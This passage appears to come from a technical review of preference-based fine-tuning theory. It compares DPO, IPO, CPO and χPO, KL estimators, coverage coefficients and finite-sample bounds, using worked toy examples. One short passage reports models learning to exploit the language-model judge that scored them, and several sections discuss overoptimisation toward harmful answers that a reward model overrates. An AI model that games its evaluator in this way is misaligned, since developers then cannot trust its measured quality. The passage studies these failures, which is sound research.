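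AuxDPO clearly outperformed DPO when researchers froze most of the network and trained only the last layer or a small add-on to it, the settings in which the policy is least flexible. This is more direct evidence that AuxDPO works for the stated reason than better scores alone, because the offsets might also improve scores by absorbing noisy labels. None of these tests measured harmful behaviour.

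### Preferences that look certain

If raters always prefer A to B, the Bradley-Terry model can match their choices only with an infinite reward difference. The formula for the optimum then gives B zero probability no matter how large β is, so the KL penalty no longer keeps the policy close to the reference policy.

This can happen even when raters as a whole are not unanimous. Azar and colleagues give the example of a true preference of 80% for response A, with only a few labels in the data. Three independent raters will all choose A about half the time, and a pair with a single label always looks unanimous. When all of a pair's labels agree, its DPO loss is −ln σ(u), which keeps falling as u grows and never reaches a minimum.

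In principle RLHF has the same problem, since it has the same optimum. Azar and colleagues argue that it does better in practice because its reward models do not reach infinite scores, and developers regularise them to keep the scores moderate. The KL penalty therefore still has an effect. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this protection. RLHF stays closer to the reference model in this case because it does not reach the optimum that the two methods share in theory.

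Azar and colleagues propose an alternative, *identity preference optimisation* (IPO). Under the Bradley-Terry model, RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the average log-odds of being preferred, which have no upper limit. IPO maximises the probability of being preferred to a response drawn from the distribution that supplied the comparisons, and a probability cannot exceed 1. The penalty stays the same. For one comparison, the IPO loss is

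(ln[π(w)/π₀(w)] − ln[π(l)/π₀(l)] − 1/(2β))².

IPO pulls the change in log-odds for each comparison toward 1/(2β) instead of increasing it without limit. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that the squared loss discourages the policy's log-probability ratios from moving far from the reference model's. If the reference model gives two responses equal probability and raters always choose A, DPO sends A to 100% at any β. IPO gives A 73% at β = 0.5 and 99.3% at β = 0.1, so the penalty again limits how far the policy moves from the reference model.

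Azar and colleagues prove that the IPO loss has a unique minimum, without assuming the Bradley-Terry model, as long as the comparisons cover the same responses as the reference model. But IPO optimizes a different objective from RLHF. If raters choose A 73% of the time and β is 0.5, the IPO optimum chooses A 61% of the time, while the KL-optimal policy for the Bradley-Terry reward chooses it 88% of the time. Each policy is exactly optimal for its own objective, so a developer has to choose between them on other grounds.

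The evidence for IPO is mixed. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes a small simulated choice problem in which DPO was prone to overfitting that IPO could avoid. Training on UltraFeedback with IPO gave a score of 31.7% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 27.1% with DPO. But IPO does not solve the problem of a limited network. On the lopsided data in the three-response example, it favours the wrong response, as DPO does, but it moves less far, and the expected reward falls to 0.97 instead of DPO's 0.90.

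### Does a bad reference model break the equivalence?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence needs a further premise. Their central theorem states that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective if and only if, for every pair in the data,

ln[π₀(w)/π₀(l)] > −[r(w) − r(l)]/β.

This condition holds exactly when the KL-optimal policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. It fails when the reference model favors the rejected response too strongly for the reward difference to overcome. In that case, according to the theorem, DPO optimizes a different objective from RLHF.

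Under the four premises above, the "only if" half of the theorem does not hold. Substituting the optimal policy into the Bradley-Terry model requires only that the change in the log-odds of w over l from π₀ to π⋆ equal the reward difference divided by β. This is true whether the final log-odds are positive or negative, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. Their argument is instead that the loss −ln σ(u) always falls as w gains probability, so DPO's optimum has infinite odds in favour of w. But this counts only the labels in which w won. Under the Bradley-Terry model, some raters choose l, and Azar and colleagues include both outcomes in their loss for unlimited data.

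Suppose the reference model gives the better of two answers 5% of the time and the worse one 95% of the time. The reward difference is 1 and β is 0.5, so 73% of labels favour the better answer. The condition fails because the reference model's log-odds for the better answer are −2.94, which is below −2. The KL-optimal policy multiplies the reference odds of 5 to 95 by e², so it gives the better answer 28% of the time.

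| Probability of the better answer | Objective J | DPO loss, all labels | DPO loss, only labels for the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (reference model) | 0.050 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 28% (KL-optimal policy) | 0.139 | 0.582 | 0.313 |
| 50% | 0.085 | 0.602 | 0.207 |
| 90% | −0.288 | 0.765 | 0.074 |

When all the labels count, the policy with the highest J also has the lowest DPO loss, so DPO and RLHF still have the same optimum. Only the last column is consistent with the theorem.

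The published proof has the same gap. It starts from the KL-optimal policy, shifts a little probability toward w, and calculates that the loss goes down. The calculation never uses the assumption that the condition has failed, so it would equally show that DPO misses the KL-optimal policy when the condition holds, which contradicts the other half of the theorem. If the data contain one label per pair, DPO does push the odds up without limit, whether or not the condition holds. Azar and colleagues identified this problem.

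The condition does indicate a weakness in the objective itself. In the example, an exactly optimal policy gives the worse answer 72% of the time, even though most raters recognise the better one. Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF would return such a policy too. They call this the correct trade-off for the stated objective and say developers can diagnose and address it by changing β. Halving β to 0.25 would make the policy give the better answer 74% of the time.

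Yang and colleagues measured how often the condition fails in comparisons for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. At β = 0.1, the condition failed for 45.5% of pairs. The reference model's log-odds had a standard deviation of 46.7 nats, while the reward difference divided by β averaged only 0.2. That average implies a reward difference of 0.02, for which the Bradley-Terry model predicts that raters would split almost evenly, so the scores were probably not on the Bradley-Terry scale. Still, even a reward difference of 1 would add only 10 nats.

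The KL-optimal policy therefore probably does rank many rejected texts above preferred ones in these data. The 45.5% is a weaker guide to the policy's usual behaviour than it seems, because any particular long text has a tiny probability, which a difference in length or wording can change by tens of nats. A model may give good answers most of the time and still assign a specific good answer a lower probability than a specific bad one.

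To remedy this, Yang and colleagues propose *constrained preference optimisation* (CPO), which adds to J a term, weighted by γ, that rewards high log-odds for preferred responses. In the loss, this term becomes a margin of γ[1/π₀(w) + 1/π₀(l)] that the policy has to overcome. In the example, a γ of 0.0224 raises the probability of the better answer from 28% to 50%, and a larger γ raises it further. They prove that a large enough γ makes every preferred response more probable than its rejected alternative. The policy is then optimal for a different objective, and at 50% it does worse on the original one, with J falling from 0.139 to 0.085.

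The margin also approximates the optimal policy's probabilities with the reference model's. Yang and colleagues bound the resulting error only for γ below about 0.18β. Their main experiments use γ = 0.25, so the bound would apply only if β were at least 1.36, and far larger for improbable texts.

In those experiments, CPO did somewhat better than DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers to user requests, CPO's length-corrected win rate was 26.6%, compared with 25.1% for DPO and 20.4% for IPO. On Arena-Hard, a harder set of prompts, CPO won 32.6% and DPO 28.9%. The gap was much larger when the researchers deliberately weakened the reference model by training it on rejected responses. When they used a fifth of the data this way, the corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 27.6% for CPO and 17.2% for DPO. This is good evidence that DPO depends heavily on its reference model,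 but it doesn't show that RLHF would have done better, because the researchers did not train an RLHF model from the same starting point.

They also propose a version with a hard constraint on every pair, which they have not yet tested. Both versions rely on the labels more than DPO does, and Yang and colleagues warn that CPO may amplify biases in the data. If most raters in the example had favoured the wrong answer, and the reference model had rightly given it a probability of only 5%, the same margin would have raised that probability to 50%.

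## Does training reach the optimum that the theorem describes?

Even when DPO and RLHF share an optimum, a developer gets whatever policy exists when training stops. The optimality proof showed that this policy's objective value is β · KL(π ‖ π⋆) below the maximum, so the gap measures how far the policy is from the optimal policy π⋆.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that this also implies that, among the policies a limited network can represent, the one with the highest J has the smallest divergence from π⋆.

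### What a small shortfall allows

Dividing the shortfall by β gives the divergence in nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that the two policies assign to any set of responses differ by at most √(KL/2). A shortfall of 0.01 at β = 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.1 nats, so the probabilities can differ by at most about 22 percentage points. The bound is close to tight here, since a policy that gives some kind of answer 61% of the time, when the optimum gives it 39% of the time, can have a divergence of just under 0.1 nats.

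A margin of 22 percentage points is too wide to be useful for rare behaviour, but the divergence can be calculated exactly for a single kind of answer. If the optimum gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 responses, a policy with this shortfall can give it 37 times in 1,000. A policy with the same shortfall can also stop giving a whole group of answers, such as those with a warning, even if they make up 9.5% of the optimum's responses. To guarantee that the harmful answer appears at most twice in 1,000 responses, the shortfall would have to be below 0.00004. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1, measuring J that precisely takes hundreds of millions of responses. Sampling ten thousand responses and counting the harmful ones would take far less work.

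The shortfall is also an average over prompts. If 1% of prompts account for all of it, the divergence on those prompts is 10 nats. With that much divergence, the trained model could always give a response that the optimum would give only once in 22,000 times.

A policy with a smaller shortfall can behave less like the optimum. Dymetman's example has five responses, three of them correct, and gives a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. When β is small, the optimum divides nearly all its probability among the correct responses, at 20%, 44% and 36%. One policy keeps those proportions but is wrong 7% of the time. Another is wrong only 2% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single response. At β = 0.05 their shortfalls are 0.057 and 0.047, so the second policy does better on the objective. But matching the optimum would require moving 54% of the second policy's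 probability, compared with 7% of the first's. Dymetman argues that lowering β therefore tends to push a network that cannot represent the optimum toward a few correct answers.

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* reports a similar result in practice. Its method did about as well as PPO on the objective in summarisation and dialogue, but a language model judge consistently preferred the method's answers to PPO's.

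### How close do trained models come?

Measuring the shortfall requires the best achievable value, which nobody can compute for real text by summing over all responses. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimate it instead. They rewrite the largest possible gain in expected reward, β times the sum of the two divergences, as a covariance over responses from the reference model:

gain = Cov(r̂, exp(r̂/β)/Z)

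This form needs samples only from the reference model, not from the optimum. Each sampled response gets a score and a weight of exp(r̂/β). The weighted average score minus the plain average estimates the gain. Dividing the weighted average by β and subtracting the logarithm of the estimated Z gives the divergence. Repeating this for many values of β traces a frontier, the highest gain available at each divergence.

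The identity also helps explain why reward grew roughly with the square root of the divergence in earlier RLHF experiments. Mroueh and Nitsure's *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* proves that the reward gain is at most a multiple of √KL when extreme rewards are no more common than under a bell curve. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that if the rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the gain equals √(2σ² · KL), so doubling the gain takes four times the divergence.

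The estimate is too low when the samples miss a rare response with a high score. In the earlier three-answer example, a set of 100 samples has a 37% chance of containing no harmful answer. At β = 0.1, such a set would put the largest gain in proxy reward at about 0.4, but the true value is 2.37. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that 10 or 100 samples per prompt gave too low a limit and that about 1,000 were usually enough on their tasks, and they used 10,000.

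In their safety task, Zephyr-7B, an open model, answers prompts that try to draw out harmful responses, and a reward model trained on safety comparisons scores the answers. In their summarisation task, the smaller Pythia-1B summarises Reddit posts. They compared DPO with three methods that use the reward model:

- *Best-of-N sampling* draws N responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward, without any training.
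- PPO trains the model on its own responses, in steps of limited size, and raises the probability of those that score better than a second network predicted.
- *GRPO* (group relative policy optimisation) replaces that prediction with the average score of several responses to the same prompt.

The table gives the largest gain that each method reached within the range of divergences on the estimated frontier.

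| Method | Safety: reward gain | Share of limit | Summarisation: reward gain | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 100% | 0.387 | 100% |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 98% | 0.385 | 99% |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 77% | 0.282 | 73% |
| PPO | 2.084 | 75% | 0.214 | 55% |
| DPO | 1.690 | 61% | 0.218 | 56% |

The figures for GRPO, PPO and DPO are the best of 13 to 18 settings each. PPO's summarisation figure comes from a noisy run that Monteiro Paes and colleagues left out of their main comparison; PPO's best remaining run reached 0.187. The three trained methods were also below the limit at every divergence tested. At equal divergence the penalties cancel, so the gap in reward equals the shortfall in J for the β at that point on the frontier.

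Best-of-N's near-perfect result is partly an artifact of how the limit is estimated. A divergence estimated from n samples cannot exceed ln n, which is 9.21 for 10,000 samples, and the safety frontier ends at 9.14. At that end, nearly all the weight falls on the highest-scoring of the 10,000 samples, which is also the response that best-of-10,000 returns. The true limit may be higher there, in which case the trained methods fall even further short of it. Best-of-N also has to generate and score almost 10,000 responses per query to reach that end of the frontier, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues consider impractical.

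Settings that do not appear in the theorem made a large difference. With β at 0.01 on the safety task, DPO gained 1.690 at one learning rate (the size of each training step) and 0.516 at a rate ten times higher. The learning rate affects the path training takes and where it stops, but not the optimum.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues call the gap a structural limitation of these methods but leave its cause open. They suggest that training may use too few responses per prompt. The results cover only two tasks and two fairly small models, so they don't rule out poor tuning. Part of DPO's gap may also arise because DPO never trains on the reward model used to score it.

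*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that training can stall when the policy's usual responses have nearly equal rewards after the penalty, because the gradient of J, which sets the next training step, almost vanishes. In GRPO, a group of responses with identical rewards contributes no reward signal at all, as *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) explains. Suppose a policy gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 times and otherwise gives safe answers with identical rewards, and training draws eight responses per prompt. More than 99% of the groups contain no harmful answer, so they provide no reward signal against it. The formula for the optimum can reduce a rare answer's probability by a large factor, but training on samples does less to reduce it as the answer becomes rarer.

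### Estimating the penalty

PPO and GRPO also have to estimate the KL penalty from sampled responses. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares two common estimators. For a sampled response, *k1* is ln(π/π₀) and *k3* is π₀/π − 1 − ln(π₀/π). *k3* is never negative and tends to vary less. Both average to the true divergence when the samples come from the current policy.

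An estimator with the right average can still have the wrong gradient, because changing a parameter changes both the estimate for each response and how often that response occurs. Developers can put the estimate in the training loss, which captures only the change in the estimates, or subtract it from the reward, which captures only the change in how often responses occur.

The painkiller policy that gives A 90% of the time, with an even reference model, shows how much this matters. In the table below, the middle column gives the average pull on the log-odds of A, where a positive number means a pull back toward the reference model. The last column gives what Shah and colleagues observed when they trained language models.

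| Estimator and placement | Pull toward the reference model | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact KL divergence | 0.198 | – |
| k1 in the reward | 0.198 | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable |
| k3 in the reward | −0.202 | Collapse |
| k3 in the loss | 0.400 | Stable |

With k1 in the loss, the penalty has no effect on average and only adds noise. With k3 in the reward, the penalty pushes this policy away from the reference model. GRPO popularised putting k3 in the loss, which trains stably but corresponds to penalising KL(π₀ ‖ π) instead of KL(π ‖ π₀).

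For a single choice among responses, this changes the optimum. At β = 0.5, the probability of A in the two-answer example becomes 81% instead of 88%. In the three-answer example, the probability of the harmful answer rises to 79%, compared with 45.5% under the KL-optimal policy. The exchanged divergence mainly penalises a policy for abandoning the reference model's usual answers, and penalises it little for making a rare answer common. For longer texts, the correspondence holds only token by token. GRPO also divides the rewards for each prompt by their spread, which has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying β by that spread, so no single β applies to the whole run. The derivation by Shah and colleagues shows that GRPO's usual implementation does not optimise the KL-controlled objective, contrary to Dymetman's statement that GRPO optimises "precisely the KL-controlled objective".

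Shah and colleagues trained the open models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics. At β = 0.05, Qwen's accuracy averaged 6% higher on mathematics tests and 19% higher on college science questions with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss. For Llama, the differences were 16% and 4%. The tests did not measure harm.

Large training runs often use responses generated by a slightly older copy of the model, which makes all four placements biased. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes a third estimator, k2, which has the wrong average but the right gradient when the samples come from the current model. With older samples, its gradient is biased too.

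Some developers also clip the log-ratio ln(π/π₀) to between −τ and τ, so that a few extreme samples do not destabilise training. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) shows that clipping reduces sampling noise but leaves a mismatch with J that more data does not remove. In the three-answer example at β = 1, a policy that always gives the harmful answer should incur a penalty of 4.61, but if τ is 2, the penalty is only 2. That policy's true J is −1.61, but its clipped objective is 1.00, which is higher than the KL-optimal policy's 0.82.

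When developers put k1 in the reward and use fresh samples, the theorem's optimum is still the target of training, and training can miss it only because of noise, unfinished training or a limited network. Putting k3 in the loss or clipping the log-ratio changes the target. The shortfall identity still holds, but it then measures the distance to a policy that further training would not reach.

Resetting the reference model also changes the target. After each stage of training, the developer makes the current policy the new reference model. If every stage reaches its optimum, stage i ends at the optimum for the original reference model with a penalty of β/i, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). In the three-answer example, four stages at β = 2 therefore end at the policy for β = 0.5, and the probability of the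 harmful answer rises from 3.1% after the first stage to 45.5% after the fourth. In the paper's experiments, keeping the original reference model and lowering β on the matching schedule gave worse results than resetting. Both procedures have the same optimum at every stage, so at least one of them did not reach it.

### Training without the penalty

Many developers have recently trained reasoning models without the KL penalty. The reward in this work usually comes from an automatic check, such as whether a final answer is correct or a program passes its tests. Shah and colleagues cite the argument that dropping the penalty lets the model explore more and saves memory. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omits the penalty because two GPUs could not hold both the policy and the reference model. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) also sets β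 to zero. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) uses a learned reward, but it too includes no explicit KL penalty and uses the divergence only to track how far the policy has moved.

Others keep the penalty. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* uses β = 0.04. *Ring-Zero* (2026), on training a trillion-parameter model, reports that without the penalty the variety of the model's outputs collapsed and the reward eventually crashed. Shah and colleagues found that k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss both stabilised training on older samples, but in a test on code with fresh samples, the model did best with no penalty. These reasons for keeping or dropping the penalty concern stability and performance.

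Without the penalty, the theorem no longer identifies a single optimal policy. Dymetman notes that if several responses share the highest reward, every policy that gives only those responses is optimal, however little it resembles the reference model. Suppose a coding model can pass a set of tests with either of two programs, and the reference model writes the secure one 99 times as often as the one with a security flaw. For any positive β, the optimal policy keeps that ratio because the rewards are equal. At β = 0, a policy that always writes the flawed program is also optimal.

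The closed formula for π⋆ divides by β, so it is undefined when β = 0, and the shortfall identity can no longer measure distance from an optimum. The proof that DPO and RLHF share an optimum does not cover these runs either, and neither does the finite-sample bound of Ji and colleagues, which has β in the denominator. The only remaining optimality claim concerns expected reward. Which of the highest-scoring policies training reaches depends on the starting model, the algorithm and when the developer stops.

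Restoring the penalty would make the theorem relevant again, but it may not improve behaviour. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained without a penalty learned to exploit the language model judging them. When the researchers repeated the training of Llama-3.1-8B with penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1, a stronger judge detected similar exploitation at every weight.

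## How much can a finite set of comparisons guarantee?

Developers estimate the reward from a limited number of comparisons, and a policy that reaches the optimum is optimal only for that estimate. How much true reward the policy can lose as a result depends on the number of comparisons and, often more importantly, on which responses they contain.

### Accurate on the data, wrong for the policy

Suppose raters in the three-answer example now judge every pair correctly, but developers collect only 100 comparisons, sampling both responses from the reference model. Since that model gives the harmful answer 1% of the time, there is a 13% chance that none of the 200 responses is harmful. The reward model's score for the harmful answer would then have to be extrapolated from the other two answers. If that score is 3, because polished answers usually did well, it is off by 6, even if the other two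 scores are exact.

The average error is 0.06 on the reference model's responses. But the KL-optimal policy at β = 0.5 gives the harmful answer 45.5% of the time, so the average error on its responses is 2.73. Researchers call it *overoptimisation* when further training raises the proxy reward while true quality falls.

The *coverage coefficient* measures how much an error can grow in this way. When the comparisons use responses from the reference model, the coefficient of a policy π is

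C(π) = Σ π(y|x)² / π₀(y|x),

summed over responses and averaged over prompts. This is the factor by which the policy has raised a response's probability, averaged over the policy's own responses. (The bound of Ji and colleagues in the first section uses the largest such factor instead.) The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

average error on π's responses ≤ √C(π) × root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses.

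In the example, the root-mean-square error is 0.6 and C(π) is 21.2, so the limit is 2.76, just above the actual value of 2.73. The inequality also applies to a reward that stays wrong even with unlimited data, which the next section covers.

| Policy | KL from reference (nats) | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Always the useful answer | 0.51 | 1.67 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.21 | 1.79 |
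| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 1.55 | 21.2 |
| Always the harmful answer | 4.61 | 100 |

The KL divergence is a poor guide to coverage. A policy that always gives the useful answer has a higher KL divergence from the reference model than the β = 1 optimum, but a lower coverage coefficient. The mismatch can be far larger. If a policy gives some response 10% of the time and the reference model gives it once in 220,000 responses, the divergence can be as low as 0.9 nats while the coefficient is about 2,200. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy et al., 2024) concludes that a bounded divergence alone cannot guarantee a near-optimal policy, because the error can grow exponentially between the reference model and the trained one.

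### Which policies must the comparisons cover?

A method that treats the estimated reward as correct can go wrong on any response that the estimate overrates. Bounds for such methods usually require *all-policy coverage*, meaning that the amount of data needed depends on the largest coefficient among all candidate policies. This coefficient is 100 in the three-answer example and far larger for real text. If each token of a 100-token response has a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, and a policy that always gives that response has a coefficient of about 10³⁰.

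With *single-policy coverage*, the amount of data needed depends only on the coefficient of the comparison policy. If that policy always gives the useful answer, the coefficient is 1.67, however badly the data cover the harmful answer. Methods achieve such bounds through *pessimism*, which means lowering a response's estimated reward when the estimate is uncertain. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) describes a choice between two responses, one of which has a slightly higher but much less certain estimated reward. RLHF and DPO favour that response, while a pessimistic method favours the other.

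According to Song and colleagues, DPO needs all-policy coverage to be sure of reaching the optimal policy, while RLHF only needs the data to cover policies within some KL divergence of the reference model, because it penalises divergence on responses it samples during training. The earlier example in which raters compared only two refusals shows how DPO can fail without full coverage.

For the KL-regularised objective, *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that single-policy coverage is necessary and, with a pessimistic method, sufficient. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) adds that the KL-optimal policy's coverage coefficient is always finite if the data come from the reference model. The coefficient can still be large when β is small. With rewards between 0 and 1, it can be as high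 as 2.4 at β = 0.5 and about 5,500 at β = 0.1. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that coverage usually limits learning from a fixed dataset more than the complexity of the model does.

### Replacing the KL penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, obtain a single-policy bound with a small change to DPO. In DPO, the reward implied by a policy is β ln(π/π₀). Their method, χPO (chi-squared preference optimisation), uses

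β [π/π₀ + ln(π/π₀)].

When a response has become much more probable, the ratio π/π₀ is far larger than its logarithm, so a given reward allows a much smaller increase under χPO's penalty. With rewards between 0 and R, the optimal policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to about e^(R/β) under the KL penalty, but only about 1 + R/β under χPO's.

The new formula corresponds to adding a second penalty, β times the χ² divergence, to the KL-regularised objective. The χ² divergence equals (C(π) − 1)/2, so the objective now penalises poor coverage directly. The next table shows the optimum under each penalty when the reward model wrongly gives the harmful answer a score of 3.

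| β | KL penalty: harmful answers | KL penalty: true reward | χPO penalty: harmful answers | χPO penalty: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1% | 0.60 | 1.7% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 9.0% | 0.46 | 2.4% | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 45.5% | −0.87 | 4.2% | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 100.0% | −3.00 | 18.7% | 0.25 |

χPO's total penalty is stronger at the same β, which accounts for part of the difference. But no value of β takes the true reward above 0.60 with the KL penalty alone, and χPO reaches 0.67.

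The coverage inequality explains why the χ² penalty protects against errors in the reward model. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses. The reward model can overestimate a policy's reward by at most √C(π) · ε, which is at most βC(π) + ε²/(4β). Subtracting a penalty of βC(π) therefore leaves an overestimate of at most ε²/(4β) for every policy. A KL penalty cannot guarantee this in general, because a policy with a small KL divergence from the reference model can have a huge C(π).

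Huang and colleagues also construct a case in which DPO performs poorly for every β. Two responses, one good and one bad, are so rare that n comparisons may well include neither, and then the data cannot distinguish them. A small β makes DPO put most of its probability on whichever of the two has the higher estimated reward, while a large β keeps it too close to the reference model. Even with the best β for each method, DPO needs exponentially more data than χPO to match a safe, common response.

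### What the χPO theorem guarantees

The theorem has five main premises:

- Raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, with true rewards between 0 and R.
- Both responses in each comparison come from the reference model.
- The network can represent the policy that is optimal for the true reward under χPO's penalty. This is called *realisability*.
- For every candidate policy, the implied rewards of any two responses to a prompt differ by at most M (*bounded implicit rewards*). Developers can enforce this by clipping.
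- Training finds the exact minimum of the loss.

Let π′ be any policy to compare with, and let L = ln(|Π|/δ), where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. With probability at least 1 − δ, χPO's expected true reward falls short of that of π′ by at most a constant times

M e^(2R) √(C(π′)L/n) + βC(π′) + M² e^(4R) L/(βn).

This holds for every π′ at once, including the reference model, so with enough data and a suitable β the trained policy cannot be much worse than the model it started from. The shortfall here is measured in true reward, without a penalty.

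The term βC(π′) is the loss from caution, because the penalty holds the policy back even when the reward estimate is right. The last term, the ε²/(4β) from above, is the overoptimisation that remains. Raising β increases the loss from caution and reduces overoptimisation. With the best β for a given π′, the bound is proportional to its first term, but Huang and colleagues note that it is unclear how to find the best β from data. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026), another pessimistic variant of DPO, illustrates the loss from caution. In its simulations, the shortfall declined with more training data and then levelled off above zero, while the data used to calibrate the method's caution stayed fixed.

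The first term shrinks only as 1/√n. L grows slowly with the number of candidates, but that number is very large for neural networks. A network with seven billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 112 billion possible settings, which makes L about 8 × 10¹⁰. Counting settings is a crude measure of complexity, and other measures may give a much smaller number.

The factor e^(2R) arises because the size of a reward difference is hard to estimate when raters' choices are nearly unanimous. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters choose the better response 99.3% of the time when the difference is 5 and 99.8% of the time when it is 6. For a fixed shortfall, the number of comparisons needed grows as e^(4R), which is about 55 at R = 1 and about 5 × 10⁸ at R = 5.

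Even in a tiny problem, the number of comparisons needed for the guarantee grows rapidly with R. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate policies, the coverage coefficient is 1.67, δ = 0.05, M = 2R, and the theorem's unspecified constant is 1. A guarantee of coming within a tenth of the reward range then requires about 360,000 comparisons at R = 1 and about 3 trillion at R = 5. These figures are upper limits, and training may succeed with far less data, but a developer who relies on the theorem for assurance needs the full amount.

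Huang and colleagues call the exponential factor intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) shows that a method can avoid it by collecting new comparisons as it learns. New comparisons can also improve coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that training on comparisons of the current policy's responses can take fewer total samples than DPO on a fixed dataset.

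The second premise often fails. Barla and colleagues point out that the responses in UltraFeedback come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, and a developer cannot compute the probabilities that such proprietary models assign. Their alternative, PEPO, trains several DPO-style policies on separate parts of the data, takes the lowest probability that any of them gives each response (after an adjustment), and rescales the results. They prove a single-policy guarantee for PEPO that holds whatever the source of the responses, but only for a finite table of prompts and responses.

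Dropping the Bradley-Terry model is more damaging. Without it, Huang and colleagues look for a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest rival. They construct two sets of preferences for which such a policy has a coefficient of at most 2, and prove that no algorithm can come close to such a policy in both cases, however many comparisons the algorithm has.

### The summarisation experiment

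Huang and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. The table gives the percentage of its summaries that GPT-4o preferred to a baseline. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
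| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

In the first row, which uses the standard DPO settings, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. χPO's advantage is that it tolerates long training and a weak penalty, as the theory suggests. This could protect a developer who chooses β badly, but the experiment does not show that χPO beats a well-tuned DPO. χPO's win rate also fell to 48.0% after four epochs at β = 0.05, although the theorem gives no reason to stop early, because it concerns the exact minimum of the loss. The judge assessed the quality of the summaries and did not assess harm.

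### Three generalisation results from 2026

Other recent bounds make different assumptions. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a policy trained on some prompts does well on new ones. The analysis by Tang and colleagues, whose treatment of clipping was discussed earlier, also covers reward models that score responses unlike those they were trained on. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner whose set of possible reward functions does not include the true one.

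| Source | Main assumptions | What the bound limits |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The learner knows the true rewards, which are linear in fixed features. The training prompts nearly cover the features of new ones. | The shortfall in J on new prompts, which shrinks as 1/√n for n prompts |
| Tang and colleagues | The policy's coverage coefficient is finite, and so is the reward model's error on its training distribution. | The gap between a policy's measured objective and its true J |
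| Hong and colleagues | The learner receives noisy numerical rewards. Some available reward function is within ζ of the truth on every response, and the learner knows ζ. | The total shortfall in J over T rounds of learning |

Li and colleagues use *algorithmic stability*, which means that replacing one training prompt barely changes how well the learned policy does on any prompt. When this holds, performance in training is a good guide to performance on new prompts. Their bound leaves out the error from learning a reward, because n counts prompts rather than comparisons. For stochastic gradient ascent, which uses one prompt per step, they need n⁴ steps to bring the optimisation error down to the same order as the statistical error, or 10¹⁶ steps for 10,000 prompts. They warn that developers could underestimate alignment errors if they use the guarantees in safety-critical settings without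 allowing for misspecification.

Tang and colleagues' bound has terms for sampling, clipping and the reward model. The reward-model term applies the coverage inequality again. A root-mean-square error of 0.1 and a coverage coefficient of 21.2 make this term 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 10,000 test prompts, one response to each, β = 0.05 and log-ratios clipped at 10, the sampling error is at most 0.06 with 95% confidence. More test prompts would reduce the sampling error but not the reward-model term. Tang and colleagues note that developers usually cannot observe the reward model's error directly, because it depends on the true reward. The theorem limits only a measurement error, so it can hold even for a bad policy.

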